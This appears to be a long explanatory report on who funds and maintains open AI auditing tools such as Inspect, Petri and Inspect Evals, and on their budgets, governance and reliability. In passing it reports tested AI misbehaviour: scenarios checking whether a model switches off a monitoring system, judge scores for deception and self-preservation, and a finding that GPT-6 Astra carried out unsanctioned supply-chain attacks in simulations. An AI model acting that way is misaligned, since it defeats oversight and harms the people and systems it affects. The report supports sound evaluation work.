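# Who pays for open AI auditing tools, and who keeps them working

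## What an open auditing tool is and what it costs to keep one working

An audit of an AI model is a planned examination of its behavior, such as whether it can carry out a dangerous task or whether it deceives its users. Companies that build models, government institutes and outside researchers all run audits. They rely on software because a single audit can produce hundreds of conversations to set up, record and grade. An open auditing tool is software of this kind with public source code that anyone can download for free. Maintaining it requires money for salaries and computing time. The funders range from a national government to the companies whose models the tools test.

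### Three jobs in an audit

A framework such as the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* runs prepared tests. The institute, a government body, has published it since 2024. A test in Inspect has a dataset of questions with target answers, one or more "solvers" that put each question to the model, and a "scorer" that compares the reply with the target. In one simple example, the model reads short stories about people moving objects between rooms and has to say where a character will look for a sweater. Inspect saves a transcript of everything the model said and did.

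Some behaviour only appears in longer conversations. To test for it with Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a short instruction in plain English, which might be to pose as a hospital administrator and see whether the model switches off a monitoring system. A second model, the auditor, then plays the part, invents the files and software the story needs, and can roll the conversation back to try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 dimensions by default, including deception of users and self-preservation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built Petri on Inspect and later handed Petri to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs.

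Then someone has to read the transcripts. Docent, from the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, uses AI to help people search large numbers of transcripts for strange or unwanted behaviour. Transluce says its users include more than 25 organisations, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several independent evaluators.

### The work after release

Inspect's developers put out eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026, more than two years after the tool first appeared. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) gives a fair picture of what maintenance involves.

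Much of the maintenance work is keeping up with new models. A tool reaches a commercial model through an API, a set of rules for sending requests and reading replies, and each company writes its own. Inspect has built-in support for more than 20 model providers, according to the UK AI Security Institute. In that one month, Inspect's developers added Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Providers also change the APIs of models that a tool already supports. For example, requests to Perplexity began to fail after the company moved its Sonar models to a different API. Anthropic had a related problem with Petri, because providers have different rules about the order in which messages may appear in a conversation. Petri's developers chose conservative defaults that work almost everywhere, and accepted that a few kinds of conversation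 could not be tested on some models.

Auditing tools also depend on other people's software. According to depscope's *inspect-ai*, an automated package listing, one 2026 version of Inspect has 105 dependencies. Any of them can change without warning.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) documents one such change. Version 1.0.0 of OpenAI's Python library, which programs use to call its models, replaced the old commands. Chu and colleagues examined 27 public code repositories for safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with rules for scoring them). Of these, 21 used the library and six had dependency problems. Four still used the old commands without stating which version they needed, and two mixed old and new commands, so no single version would run them. Two researchers independently tried to fix the code. One rewrote the calls according to OpenAI's migration guide,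 while the other wrote compatibility wrappers or altered the library's internals. Both got the code to run, but they made different, undocumented changes to the test. Chu and colleagues did not measure how far the scores diverged as a result.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that an AI agent must complete at a command line. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired 28 of the tasks, 12 of which needed repair because packages, web pages or interfaces had changed after release. In one of the 12, a broken build left the grading program without a reference answer, so it gave credit for wrong outputs. The average pass rate on that task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. Across all the repairs, individual agents' scores moved by up to 12 percentage points, although the overall ranking hardly changed. Most of that movement came from fixing graders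 that had rejected valid answers, so changes after release explain only part of it.

A bug that changes a score is worse than a crash, because nothing alerts the user. In October 2026 Inspect's developers corrected two standard scorers that had awarded full marks whenever the target answer reduced to an empty string. Another fix, to the order in which some tests present text and images, came with a warning that baselines might shift on a rerun. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores go stale, describes a more drastic case, in which a mismatch between two components made the test software record every failed script as a success. Ordinary software tests missed the mismatch, and the software's developers found it only by searching the database.

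Judge models add another difficulty, because a new version can score differently from the old one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five version updates of models that graded essays, and all five changed how harshly the models graded. Nobody has shown that Petri's scores shift by a similar amount, but its maintainers have the same reason to recheck the scoring when they change the judge.

Outside contributors supply code for free, but a maintainer must review each proposed change, called a pull request, before accepting it. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes this work for Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. Contributors run leading models on part of each new test and check that the results fall within 5% of the published ones. Often they don't, because the original researchers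 left out details such as the exact model settings, and someone then has to investigate. Running the models costs money, so contributors often test a random subset, with a ceiling of $100 or 10–20% of the data. When a test's code changes, the manual checks have to be repeated.

AI can now do some of this work. Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to gather reports of faults in Terminal-Bench, diagnose them and draft repairs. Of the agents' flags, 57.1% were for tasks that the maintainers finally revised, and the agents caught 71.4% of the revised tasks. The agents had helped to build the list of revised tasks, so these figures may overstate how well they did. The maintainers did not let the agents accept their own changes. *SiliconBench* (2026), a benchmark of software for running models on desktop computers, also uses an AI agent to make updates and has people review them. In April 2026,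 a minor library update broke three of the programs it tests. Two were working again in the same cycle, and the third stayed broken.

Maintainers also have to fix security problems. Tests of AI agents often let a model run commands inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to protect the computer around it. In October, Inspect's developers stopped sandboxes from writing to the host computer's folders by default and fixed a flaw that could let an agent's commands bypass the transcript. They also placed tighter limits on which files a sandbox user may read. This created a support problem, because some older set-ups could no longer collect recordings of human test sessions.

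User support means answering questions, writing installation guides and warning users about changes of this sort. Where nobody provides it, users do the work themselves. Chu and colleagues found that only 39% of the safety benchmarks they studied ran without modification and 16% had a flawless installation guide. Their manual evaluation took more than 220 person-hours. They point out that the people who do this work are often early-career researchers, who have little influence over how benchmark developers spend their time.

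A hosted version, which runs on the makers' own servers and is used over the web, adds a cost that grows with use. People who download a tool pay for their own computing, while the makers of a hosted version pay for storage, security, and any model calls they don't charge to users. In an appeal to donors, Transluce listed a tenfold increase in its computing budget and a dedicated infrastructure team among its needs, though these were for its research as a whole and not just for Docent.

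### What an open licence guarantees

Inspect carries the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use. Anyone may read, copy, change and redistribute the code, including in a commercial product, as long as they keep the copyright notice. They may also fork it, or develop an independent copy without the original maintainers. The published code remains available even if a funder withdraws or a new owner takes the project in a direction users dislike.

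The licence does not oblige anyone to fix bugs or answer questions, or pay anyone to do so. Whoever forks the tool gets the code but takes on all the work described above, without the original maintainers' time or servers. Forking also gives them no right to decide what goes into the main version.

Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, released its own corrected copy of Terminal-Bench before the official repair. It fixed the environments of all 89 tasks and the instructions of 11, and reported that the environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. This gave users a better test sooner, but Z.ai had fitted the tasks to one agent program. Where an instruction and its grader didn't match, Z.ai changed the instruction. The official maintainers more often changed the grader, because they think spelling out what the grader checks gives away part of the solution.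 They adopted Z.ai's repair on four of the 11 tasks. Two versions of the test now exist, so a score is hard to interpret unless its publisher says which one was used.

### Where the money comes from

A government can put maintainers on its own payroll, as the UK AI Security Institute does with Inspect, or contract the work out. Abbas and colleagues at Arcadia Impact name the institute as the funder of the development and maintenance of Inspect Evals. Payroll funding lasts as long as the government keeps the programme, but a contract has an end date and covers maintenance only if maintenance is a listed deliverable.

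Philanthropic grants fill some funding gaps. A bridge grant, for example, covers costs for a short time until longer-term funding is found. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, paid to coordinate the volunteers who add tests to Inspect Evals. AI developers can also support a tool by assigning their own staff to it, giving money to an outside maintainer, or handing over the tool.

Some organisations also charge for services. Earned revenue, which comes from customers and contracts rather than grants and donations, made up about 20% of Transluce's funding at the time of its appeal. Part of its contract work was for the EU AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI regulation.

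Finally, users donate labour by reporting faults, writing code and contributing whole tests. This lowers costs but does not eliminate them. Inspect Evals, for example, organised volunteers into five-week cohorts with one technical project manager for every five to ten engineers, and somebody had to pay for that coordination.

Upkeep is hard to fund from most of these sources because the credit goes to new work. Chu and colleagues make this argument about universities, where researchers get good reviews and citations for a new benchmark regardless of the state of its code two years later. Short funding cycles and shifting research interests make the problem worse. Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement in code quality over the period they studied, which fits their argument but doesn't prove that incentives are the cause.

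### Three yardsticks

Perceived independence is whether outsiders believe that the payer did not shape the tool or its results. It matters even when the code is public, because somebody still chooses defaults such as which behaviours Petri's judge scores and how it defines them. One reason Anthropic gave for transferring Petri was that the move would help its results to be seen as neutral and credible. That is a statement of intent, and better evidence would be a public list of funders, the employers of the people who may accept changes to the code, written rules on conflicts of interest, and use of the tool by the payer's competitors. Buchanan and colleagues name Anthropic and Google DeepMind among several dozen supporters of their work on Terminal-Bench, which ranks models from both. Readers who know this can check the repairs for favouritism, but the disclosure alone cannot show whether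 there was any.

Longevity is how long a tool is maintained and whether it survives the loss of its funder. Release dates and the date of the last code change are easy to check. For example, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) came out three months after the original, with 70 new scenarios. These dates show that a project is active now, but they don't help much in predicting whether it will be maintained next year. Predicting that requires the end date of the funding, the number of organisations that employ maintainers, and a written plan for updates and retirement. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting on AI tests, includes such a plan among its fields. The strongest evidence is that a tool has already outlived a funder, but this is available only after the funder has gone.

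Code that still runs may also be no help in checking old results. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tried to reconstruct past claims for 124 tests in Inspect Evals. They could not do so for 110 of them because the evidence they needed, such as the original model outputs or the judge's decisions, was not attached.

Responsiveness is how quickly, and for whom, maintainers fix bugs, review contributions and add features. The obvious measures are the time to a first reply and the time from a pull request to a decision, ideally with outsiders and the payer's own staff counted separately. These numbers are noisy. Chu and colleagues found faster replies in benchmark repositories than in others on the same safety topics, but when they left out one benchmark at a time, the difference stayed statistically significant in only 16 of 31 runs. Speed is also only one part of responsiveness.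 *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, lists less control over high-level decisions among the drawbacks of giving up its in-house framework. Apollo's own software put more weight on type safety, a way of catching programming errors early, and Apollo expected that difference to persist. Outside users like Apollo can propose changes, but the people who can merge code decide whether to accept them.

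## Inspect: a framework built on a government budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Inspect for its own tests and released it as open source in May 2024. Taxpayers fund the institute, so they pay for software that companies, nonprofits and other governments use for free. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, has since founded Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that took over Petri and makes companion tools for Inspect. In July 2026 a new prime minister abolished the department that held the institute's budget.

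### Where Inspect came from

In June 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher, according to a May 2024 post by Ian Hogarth, chair of what was then called the AI Safety Institute. By the time of the post, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. The team was growing fast and testing models from several companies, so it needed a common way to write tests and compare results. Allaire led the development of Inspect as a staff engineer. He had previously worked on RStudio and Quarto, two popular open-source programs for data analysis and technical publishing.

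Inspect first appeared on the Python Package Index on 3 April 2024, about a month before its official release, according to the release history in the AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026).

Allaire (2024), in *Case Study*, explains why the government published its testing software. The institute wanted people to trust its methods, and outside researchers can check a method properly only if they can read the code. It also wanted other organisations to use and improve Inspect, so it chose the permissive MIT licence. Allaire argues that shared development would keep Inspect from serving one organisation's narrow interests.

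His account appeared in a report by OpenUK, a body that promotes open technology. It is good evidence of what the institute wanted in 2024, but it contains no figures on outside contributions. The repository shows in part whether outsiders shared the work.

### Who writes the code

The main copy of Inspect is in a government account on GitHub, a website where developers store code. The account, UKGovernmentBEIS, is named after a business department that the government broke up in 2023. Whoever runs the account decides who can merge changes, so the government formally controls Inspect.

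A few people write most of Inspect's code. By about the start of September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an online index of open-source software, had counted 1,613 pull requests from 155 accounts. Two accounts that appear to be Allaire's, jjallaire and jjallaire-aisi, had opened 655 of them, and an account called dragonstyle had opened another 345. Together, these three opened 62% of the total. Six more of the 15 busiest accounts have usernames that include a government tag such as "aisi", "dsit" or "gov", and they opened 137, or 8%. An automated account that updates dependencies opened 33. The remaining accounts opened 443, or 27%.

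Usernames are poor evidence of who paid for the work. Allaire seems to have used one account with the institute's initials and another without them, and some civil servants may use personal accounts. Pull requests also range from a corrected typo to a month's work, and about a quarter of those counted were never merged. Still, the figures clearly show that Inspect depends heavily on two or three people. Only two accounts could publish new versions to the package index.

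Allaire, the most productive of those people, was on the institute's staff in November 2024 but now runs an outside organisation. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* quoted him as "creator of Inspect and founder at Meridian Labs".

Meridian Labs keeps its tools in its own GitHub account. One of them, *Inspect Scout*, helps researchers analyse transcripts. Others connect Inspect to more kinds of sandbox or to tests written in other formats. Because the institute designed Inspect so that separate packages can extend it, Meridian Labs can add a feature without asking the government to merge anything. Broadly, the government account holds the core framework and Meridian Labs holds a growing set of packages around it, so someone who uses both relies on two organisations to keep their software working.

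The institute has not disclosed in Inspect's repository, its documentation or the playbook announcement whether public money pays for Meridian Labs' work on Inspect. This matters for judging how long Inspect will last, because if the institute does pay, a single government decision could stop work at both organisations. If it doesn't, Meridian Labs' funders are covering part of the cost of maintaining a government tool, and the official budget understates what Inspect costs.

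The split also offers some protection against a government funding cut. The code is under an open licence and its main author already works elsewhere, which is a better starting point for a fork than most projects have. But the institute could keep its full budget and still lose a lot of knowledge about Inspect if Meridian Labs ran out of money.

### How fast the work goes

The AI Security Institute's release history for Inspect lists 55 versions in the last nine months of 2024, 101 in 2025 and 93 in 2026 up to 26 September. The 2026 versions came out about every three days on average, and the longest gap was 13 days, in September.

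This pace suits people who need a new model supported in the week it comes out, but it is less convenient for anyone who wants to finish a long study on one version. The developers still classify Inspect as beta software, and every version since late April 2024 has been numbered 0.3.x. By convention, a version number below 1.0 means the software may still change in ways that break users' code.

The maintainers also closed issues and pull requests quickly, after averages of nine days and about 24 hours respectively, according to Ecosyste.ms. The pull request average is weak evidence of how quickly they respond to outsiders, because most pull requests came from the core developers, who can merge their own work quickly, and a handful of slow reviews for outsiders would hardly change it. The issue average is a little more informative, since 192 different accounts had reported issues, but Allaire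 was also the most frequent reporter.

The same listing shows 1.9 million downloads in a month. Automated systems often download a package again each time they run a test, so this is not a count of users.

### What the government budgets

The government publishes a budget for the institute but not for Inspect. In June 2025 the Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists this as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan.

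DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures that October. The institute had £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and would have £60 million in each of the next four years. That is a 9% cut followed by no increases, so inflation would reduce what the budget could buy each year. DSIT expected its total research budget to grow faster than inflation over the same period. According to a footnote, the institute's money was for planned activity "to maintain current operations".

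DSIT did not break down the £60 million into salaries, computing and grants, and its table has no entry for Inspect. Outsiders can't tell how many engineers work on the tool, or whether that number rose or fell last year. Inspect probably accounts for a small share of the budget. If the institute employed ten people on it at an assumed cost of £150,000 each per year, it would be spending £1.5 million a year, or 2.5% of its budget.

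Being a small part of a larger budget protects Inspect as long as the AI Security Institute needs it. The institute runs many of its evaluations of leading models on the framework, so cutting the maintainers would disrupt its work and save very little. The maintainers don't have to apply for a new grant every year or persuade donors to fund bug fixes. The institute also has an immediate reason to fix whatever gets in its researchers' way. On 1 October 2026 it reported on security changes to its evaluations of frontier models, and that month Inspect's developers tightened the rules for sandboxes. The timing suggests that they did at least some of that work to meet the institute's needs, and every other user benefited.

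The protection disappears if the institute's needs change. With no published budget line for Inspect, managers could move its engineers to another project without announcing a cut, and users might notice only when releases slowed. The institute could also replace Inspect, as Apollo Research replaced its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. Outside users have no contract with the institute and no vote on how it assigns its staff.

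Ministers can also revise the larger sum, although it is allocated for four years, longer than most grants last. DSIT described its figures as a guide and reserved the right to move money between years and to "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected".

### A reorganisation and a larger budget

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), science and technology joined a renamed business department, digital services went to the culture department, and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

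The institute ended up closer to the prime minister than before, which observers had not expected a year earlier. According to Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025), a law firm's briefing, the £240 million was to go to the institute as it separated from government and became an arm's-length body. Such bodies make their daily decisions at some distance from ministers.

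Members of the House of Lords worried about the interruption. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, which he called equivalent to three generations of frontier models. He asked whether the institute could keep up its momentum. Ruth Anderson, the minister who replied, said the institute would become part of the prime minister's office and pointed to the new cabinet role for the AI minister. She confirmed the £9.22 billion budget of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, but Computer Weekly reports no similar confirmation of the institute's budget.

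Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Losing staff may be a bigger danger to Inspect than a budget cut, because a few people write most of it. A department can replace lost funding within a year, but a new engineer needs time to learn a large codebase, and private companies compete for the same people.

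So far the reorganisation has not visibly slowed the work. Inspect's developers put out 11 releases in June 2026 and eight in July, the month of the announcement. They put out ten in August, ten in September up to the 26th, and at least 11 in October. These figures can't show whether the institute lost staff or whether people at Meridian Labs kept up the pace. A team can also keep publishing small fixes for a while after it stops planning larger changes.

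HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the Budget. The sum equals two years of the institute's planned funding. The Treasury's announcement doesn't specify how many years the money covers, although it does for the smaller AI Economics Institute, and it doesn't mention Inspect.

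The institute's political standing was high at the end of 2026. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that in November Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on growing risks. He also offered its expertise to AI companies and other countries, and gave it the job of drafting international standards for the G20 to discuss.

Within five months, the institute lost its parent department, moved next to the prime minister and received a large budget increase. Ministers' support made this possible, and a later government could withdraw it just as quickly. A tool with its own modest endowment would not have received the October increase, but it would have been at less risk in July.

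### Work that users add

The AI Security Institute does not pay for everything that goes into Inspect. According to the institute, more than 240 people had contributed to the framework by June 2026. That figure excludes the separate Inspect Evals collection.

Apollo Research chose Inspect because it had features that Apollo's engineers would have needed months to build. The institute highlights the secure sandboxes for agents and the tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Apollo now writes all its new evaluations on Inspect. Apollo doesn't have to build a whole framework itself, and Inspect gains another group of skilled users who report the problems they find.

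METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems can work on their own, has built an open-source platform on Inspect for running evaluations on cloud computers. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of METR's technical staff, told the institute that Inspect is "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations and that METR contributes code so that it can run larger and more complex ones.

Contributions like these tend to reflect the contributor's own needs. METR has a good reason to make Inspect faster on big jobs, but little reason to rewrite the beginner's tutorial. User contributions therefore help most with features that a well-staffed organisation badly wants, while the maintainers are left with the dull work that benefits everyone a little.

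Anthony Duong, a software engineer, raised money to work on Inspect full time through Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects. He estimated that replacing his industry salary would take about $15,000 a month. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, gave $10,000 for the first month and another $10,000 when it went well. Duong reported to his donors in *1 month full time contributing software to inspect* that the work, planned for two months, had lasted seven. He worked unpaid for five of those months while he looked for longer-term funding.

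In that time the maintainers of the Inspect repositories merged 56 of his pull requests, including 28 in the core framework and 25 in Inspect Evals. His additions included support for Google's system for operating a computer, a way to edit scores, and an adapter for tests written in another format. Meridian Labs then based parts of two of its own packages on his code.

Duong estimated that seven months of this work was worth about $105,000, and he received $20,000. The other $85,000 was unpaid work that appears in no budget. The government, Meridian Labs and every user of those features benefited from it, but a project can't rely on finding people who can work for months without pay. Duong was still asking for another $10,000 and hoping for something more permanent.

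The institute has also tried to make other organisations less dependent on its staff. In June 2026 it released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and working methods that surround Inspect. The guide has five parts:

- Evaluate covers Inspect itself.
- Isolate explains how to run untrusted code safely, with stronger containment for riskier tests.
- Connect deals with the layer between researchers and model providers, where an organisation can log each request and control spending.
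- Run describes the researcher's working platform, including machines, data and computing power.
- Scale is about hosting the largest open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on supercomputers.

Other evaluators can adopt one part of the playbook or use all five to design their own testing organisation. The institute links to the code it has published, but some of the playbook is only a description, which readers must turn into software themselves.

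Written methods are nearly as valuable as the code for Inspect's longevity. If the institute stopped maintaining Inspect, a successor would need to learn why things are set up as they are, and the playbook should shorten that process. Other governments have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools, so more than one public body would have a reason to help. But the institute calls the playbook a snapshot, and it will go out of date unless somebody keeps revising it.

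### Independence from companies and from the state

Allaire argued for Inspect partly on grounds of trust, and government funding helps with that. The AI Security Institute's core budget comes from the Treasury, so no AI company can threaten to stop paying for the framework. AI developers do contribute to the Alignment Project, a separate research fund at the institute, which the institute says reached £27 million in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new government biosecurity laboratory, which is separate from the institute. The government has announced no such support for Inspect.

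The state has its own priorities. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks. He insisted publicly that the institute's work would not change.

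Inspect can still run a test for racial bias as easily as a test for hacking skills, because the test's author decides what it measures. The government's priorities are more likely to affect which features get built first. Inspect is strong at running agents in sandboxes, which testers need when checking whether a model can break into computers but mostly don't need when checking whether it gives biased hiring advice. Apollo, an outside user, also wanted sandboxes, so its priorities happened to match the government's.

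Ministers also have conflicting aims, because they want both to control AI's risks and to encourage its use. The announcement of the institute's new name also covered an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. Since July 2026 the Cabinet Office has been responsible for AI strategy, AI adoption in the civil service and the institute that tests AI. The institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her advisory role may well give the institute's findings more weight with ministers, but it also makes it harder to present the institute as a neutral technical body.

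According to the AI Security Institute's description of its leadership, Leung previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and one of the institute's research directors came from Google DeepMind. Readers may reasonably want to know this, though a public evaluator can hardly avoid hiring from the companies it evaluates, since many of the people with the right skills work there.

The institute also needs developers' permission to test their models before release, which public money can't buy. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By September the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office neither confirmed nor denied this, according to LBC's *PM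 acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

A developer that can refuse access has some influence over the AI Security Institute without paying it anything. The institute might soften a report, or avoid building a feature that embarrasses a company, to stay on good terms. On 28 September 2026, shortly after OpenAI gave it access, the institute published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. This is some evidence that the institute will publish unwelcome results, but one case can't rule out pressure in others, and any results it decided not to publish would leave no public trace.

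Anyone with ordinary paid access to a released model can test it with Inspect, whether or not the developer cooperates with the British government. But the government pays for Inspect because the institute uses it to examine the newest models. If several developers stopped sharing those models early, ministers would get less from the institute, and its budget would be harder to defend.

Adoption by other organisations suggests, but doesn't prove, that they see Inspect as independent. Apollo and METR praised its features and its usefulness for their work, and they could have chosen it for those reasons without having any opinion about the British government. They probably care more about being able to read and fork the code than about who pays the maintainers.

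### Dioptra and Project Moonshot

The US government also funds an open testing tool, Dioptra, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement standards. Dioptra lets users measure how much an attack, such as tampering with training data, reduces a model's performance. NIST released a public version in July 2024 as part of its work under President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The published code did not depend on the order, but NIST lost one of its official reasons for working on Dioptra.

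Singapore's media and technology regulator set up a separate organisation, the AI Verify Foundation, in 2023, and the foundation launched Project Moonshot in May 2024. Moonshot combines ready-made benchmarks with red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Companies join the foundation as members, and its founding premier members, which help to set its direction, included Google, IBM and Microsoft. This gives a government-backed project a wider base of support, but it also gives a formal role to companies whose own models Moonshot can test.

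Outsiders can read the code of both tools and propose changes on GitHub, as they can with Inspect. The organisation that owns each repository decides what to merge.

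## Inspect Evals: a government contract, a shortfall and a bridge grant

Inspect is a framework for running tests on AI models, and Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests for it. AISI's engineers built the framework, but AISI hired an outside organisation, Arcadia Impact, to work on the collection under a series of short contracts. In autumn 2025 the contract paid for less work than the maintainers said they needed, and three grantmakers gave $50,000 to cover the gap. Another organisation, Generality Labs, now maintains the collection, and outsiders need approval before they can submit code to it.

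### From examples to a shared collection

Inspect Evals lets a researcher run a well-known test with one command. The tests include GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges for AI agents. Organisations used to write their own versions of such tests. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire argued that this duplicated work and left the code without peer review.

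Inspect Evals began as a handful of examples for people learning to use Inspect. Its *About the Register* dates the launch to May 2024, when AISI released Inspect, but AISI did not announce the collection as a separate project until November 2024. By then more than a dozen users had contributed tests. AISI's partners were Arcadia Impact in London and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre.

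Arcadia Impact runs several programmes for people who want to work on AI safety. One of them, the AI Safety Engineering Taskforce, began managing Inspect Evals under an AISI contract in January 2025. In an application for extra funding that autumn, Arcadia estimated that its work so far was worth about £110,000. It could not give an exact figure because the first contract also covered related work. Even before the shortfall, Arcadia had often paid contractors from its own budget, for example to build a model for estimating costs.

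AISI, the main customer, paid for the work and also influenced the collection's quality rules. According to Abbas and colleagues, the maintainers followed a testing standard that AISI had written for its own evaluations of autonomous systems. The standard requires contributors to write automated checks for any custom tool or scorer. Other users benefited from these checks for free.

The collection grew from more than 70 tests in July 2025 to more than 90 in September and more than 120 by May 2026. Each new test brought its own dependencies and users, and Arcadia said the growing number of contributors also meant more pull requests to review.

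### The arithmetic of the shortfall

Arcadia asked AISI to raise the capacity it paid for from 1.5 to 3.0 full-time equivalents (FTE), but AISI agreed to pay for only 1.2. Arcadia attributed this to AISI's limited budget and to value added tax (VAT), a 20% sales tax that the contract price now had to include. All the figures come from Arcadia's own funding application, and Arcadia shared some details of the budget changes only with donors who asked.

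Arcadia did not separate the effects of the two causes, but the tax could explain almost all of the drop from 1.5 to 1.2 FTE. If a fixed sum has to include a 20% tax, one-sixth of it goes to the tax authority, so a sum that previously paid for 1.5 FTE would now pay for 1.25. AISI may therefore have kept its spending about level and turned down the increase, while part of the fee went back to the Treasury as tax.

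Arcadia expected £53,000 from AISI for September to November 2025, or nearly £18,000 a month. It estimated £110,000 for the previous eight months, or about £14,000 a month. Even allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate, AISI does not seem to have been withdrawing from the project. The shortfall arose because the workload had grown faster than the contract. At the September to November rate, AISI would pay £212,000 a year, about 0.3% of its budget for that financial year.

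Arcadia sought another $50,000, which it expected to bring the total to about £90,000 and pay for roughly 3.0 FTE. The contract alone works out at £44,000 per FTE for the three months, which is hard to reconcile with £30,000 per FTE under the larger budget. Perhaps the contract had to cover fixed costs such as management first, so more of the extra money could pay for additional staff. Arcadia may also have counted people differently, since it used 1.2 for "operating capacity" and 3.0 for all its staff costs.

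According to the staff list, the 3.0 FTE would be six people working a combined 109 to 133 hours a week, with only one of them full time. He was a former AISI research engineer who planned to start in mid-October, about halfway through the contract. The others included a software engineer employed at a bank, an honours student, and an engineer who would work four to eight hours a week while also contracting for Anthropic. This arrangement let Arcadia buy small amounts of skilled time, but it also made Arcadia depend on people with other commitments.

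### What the missing hours would do to users

Users and contributors had complained about slow replies, so Arcadia set response standards, which contributors endorsed:

- Maintainers should first respond to a pull request within three days.
- They should answer follow-up messages on a pull request within 24 hours.
- They should respond to a bug report within three days, usually with a fix.

Arcadia estimated from past data that it needed at least 68 hours of software engineering to meet these standards more than 80% of the time. It expected to have fewer than 45 hours, or 66% of the minimum.

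The application does not give the period for either figure, but both are probably weekly, because 1.2 FTE at 37.5 hours a week is exactly 45 hours. If so, 68 hours is about 1.8 FTE, and even the earlier capacity of 1.5 FTE was too low to meet the standards reliably. That would fit the complaints about slow replies, although Arcadia's own spending on contractors may have made up some of the shortfall.

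The 68 hours did not include time for growing demand or urgent work. High-profile users sometimes needed help within about 24 hours, and Arcadia tried to keep spare capacity for them. It did not name them, but it listed AISI, its US counterpart and METR among the high-impact organisations that used the collection. If one such request took eight hours in a week when the team had 45, everyone else would share the remaining 37, or 54% of the hours Arcadia said ordinary work required. A shortage of maintainers therefore mostly affects the students and volunteers whose requests can wait.

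This order of priority is defensible because a government team may have little time to test a model before its release, while a volunteer's new test can usually wait a week.

Arcadia said that without more money it would have to cut either engineers or managers. Cutting engineers would nearly halt most code reviews and bug fixes. With fewer managers, the team would have less time to talk to users and funders or to check that work was finished on time.

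Arcadia also published statements from users, several of whom praised its speed. A student contributor reported that reviews usually came within 24 hours. Anthony Duong, whose grant-funded work on Inspect also included this collection, said maintainers had reviewed five of his six pull requests within three business days. An AISI researcher called the maintainers "always responsive".

These comments are hard to reconcile with the complaints. Arcadia asked for the statements to support its application, and people unhappy with the service may not have replied. The statements also describe the period before the cut, when the team had more time. Arcadia did not publish the response data behind its estimate of 68 hours, so outsiders cannot tell which experience was typical.

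### Complaints from government testers

In June 2025 Arcadia interviewed more than a dozen people who worked on evaluations, including staff at AISI, Apollo Research and the research group Epoch AI. In September it asked users of the collection for feedback. Six people at AISI and two at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that also tests AI models, sent detailed replies.

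Users did not fully trust the tests. Some crashed, while others appeared to work but gave misleading results. For example, a model might get a high score without doing the task, or fail because one of its tools was set up badly. Users therefore ran their own quality checks before relying on a result, so several organisations could end up checking the same test. The collection was meant to prevent this duplication.

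Dependencies caused some of the failures. For example, Arcadia reported that version 4.0.0 of a library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, stopped some tests from working at all.

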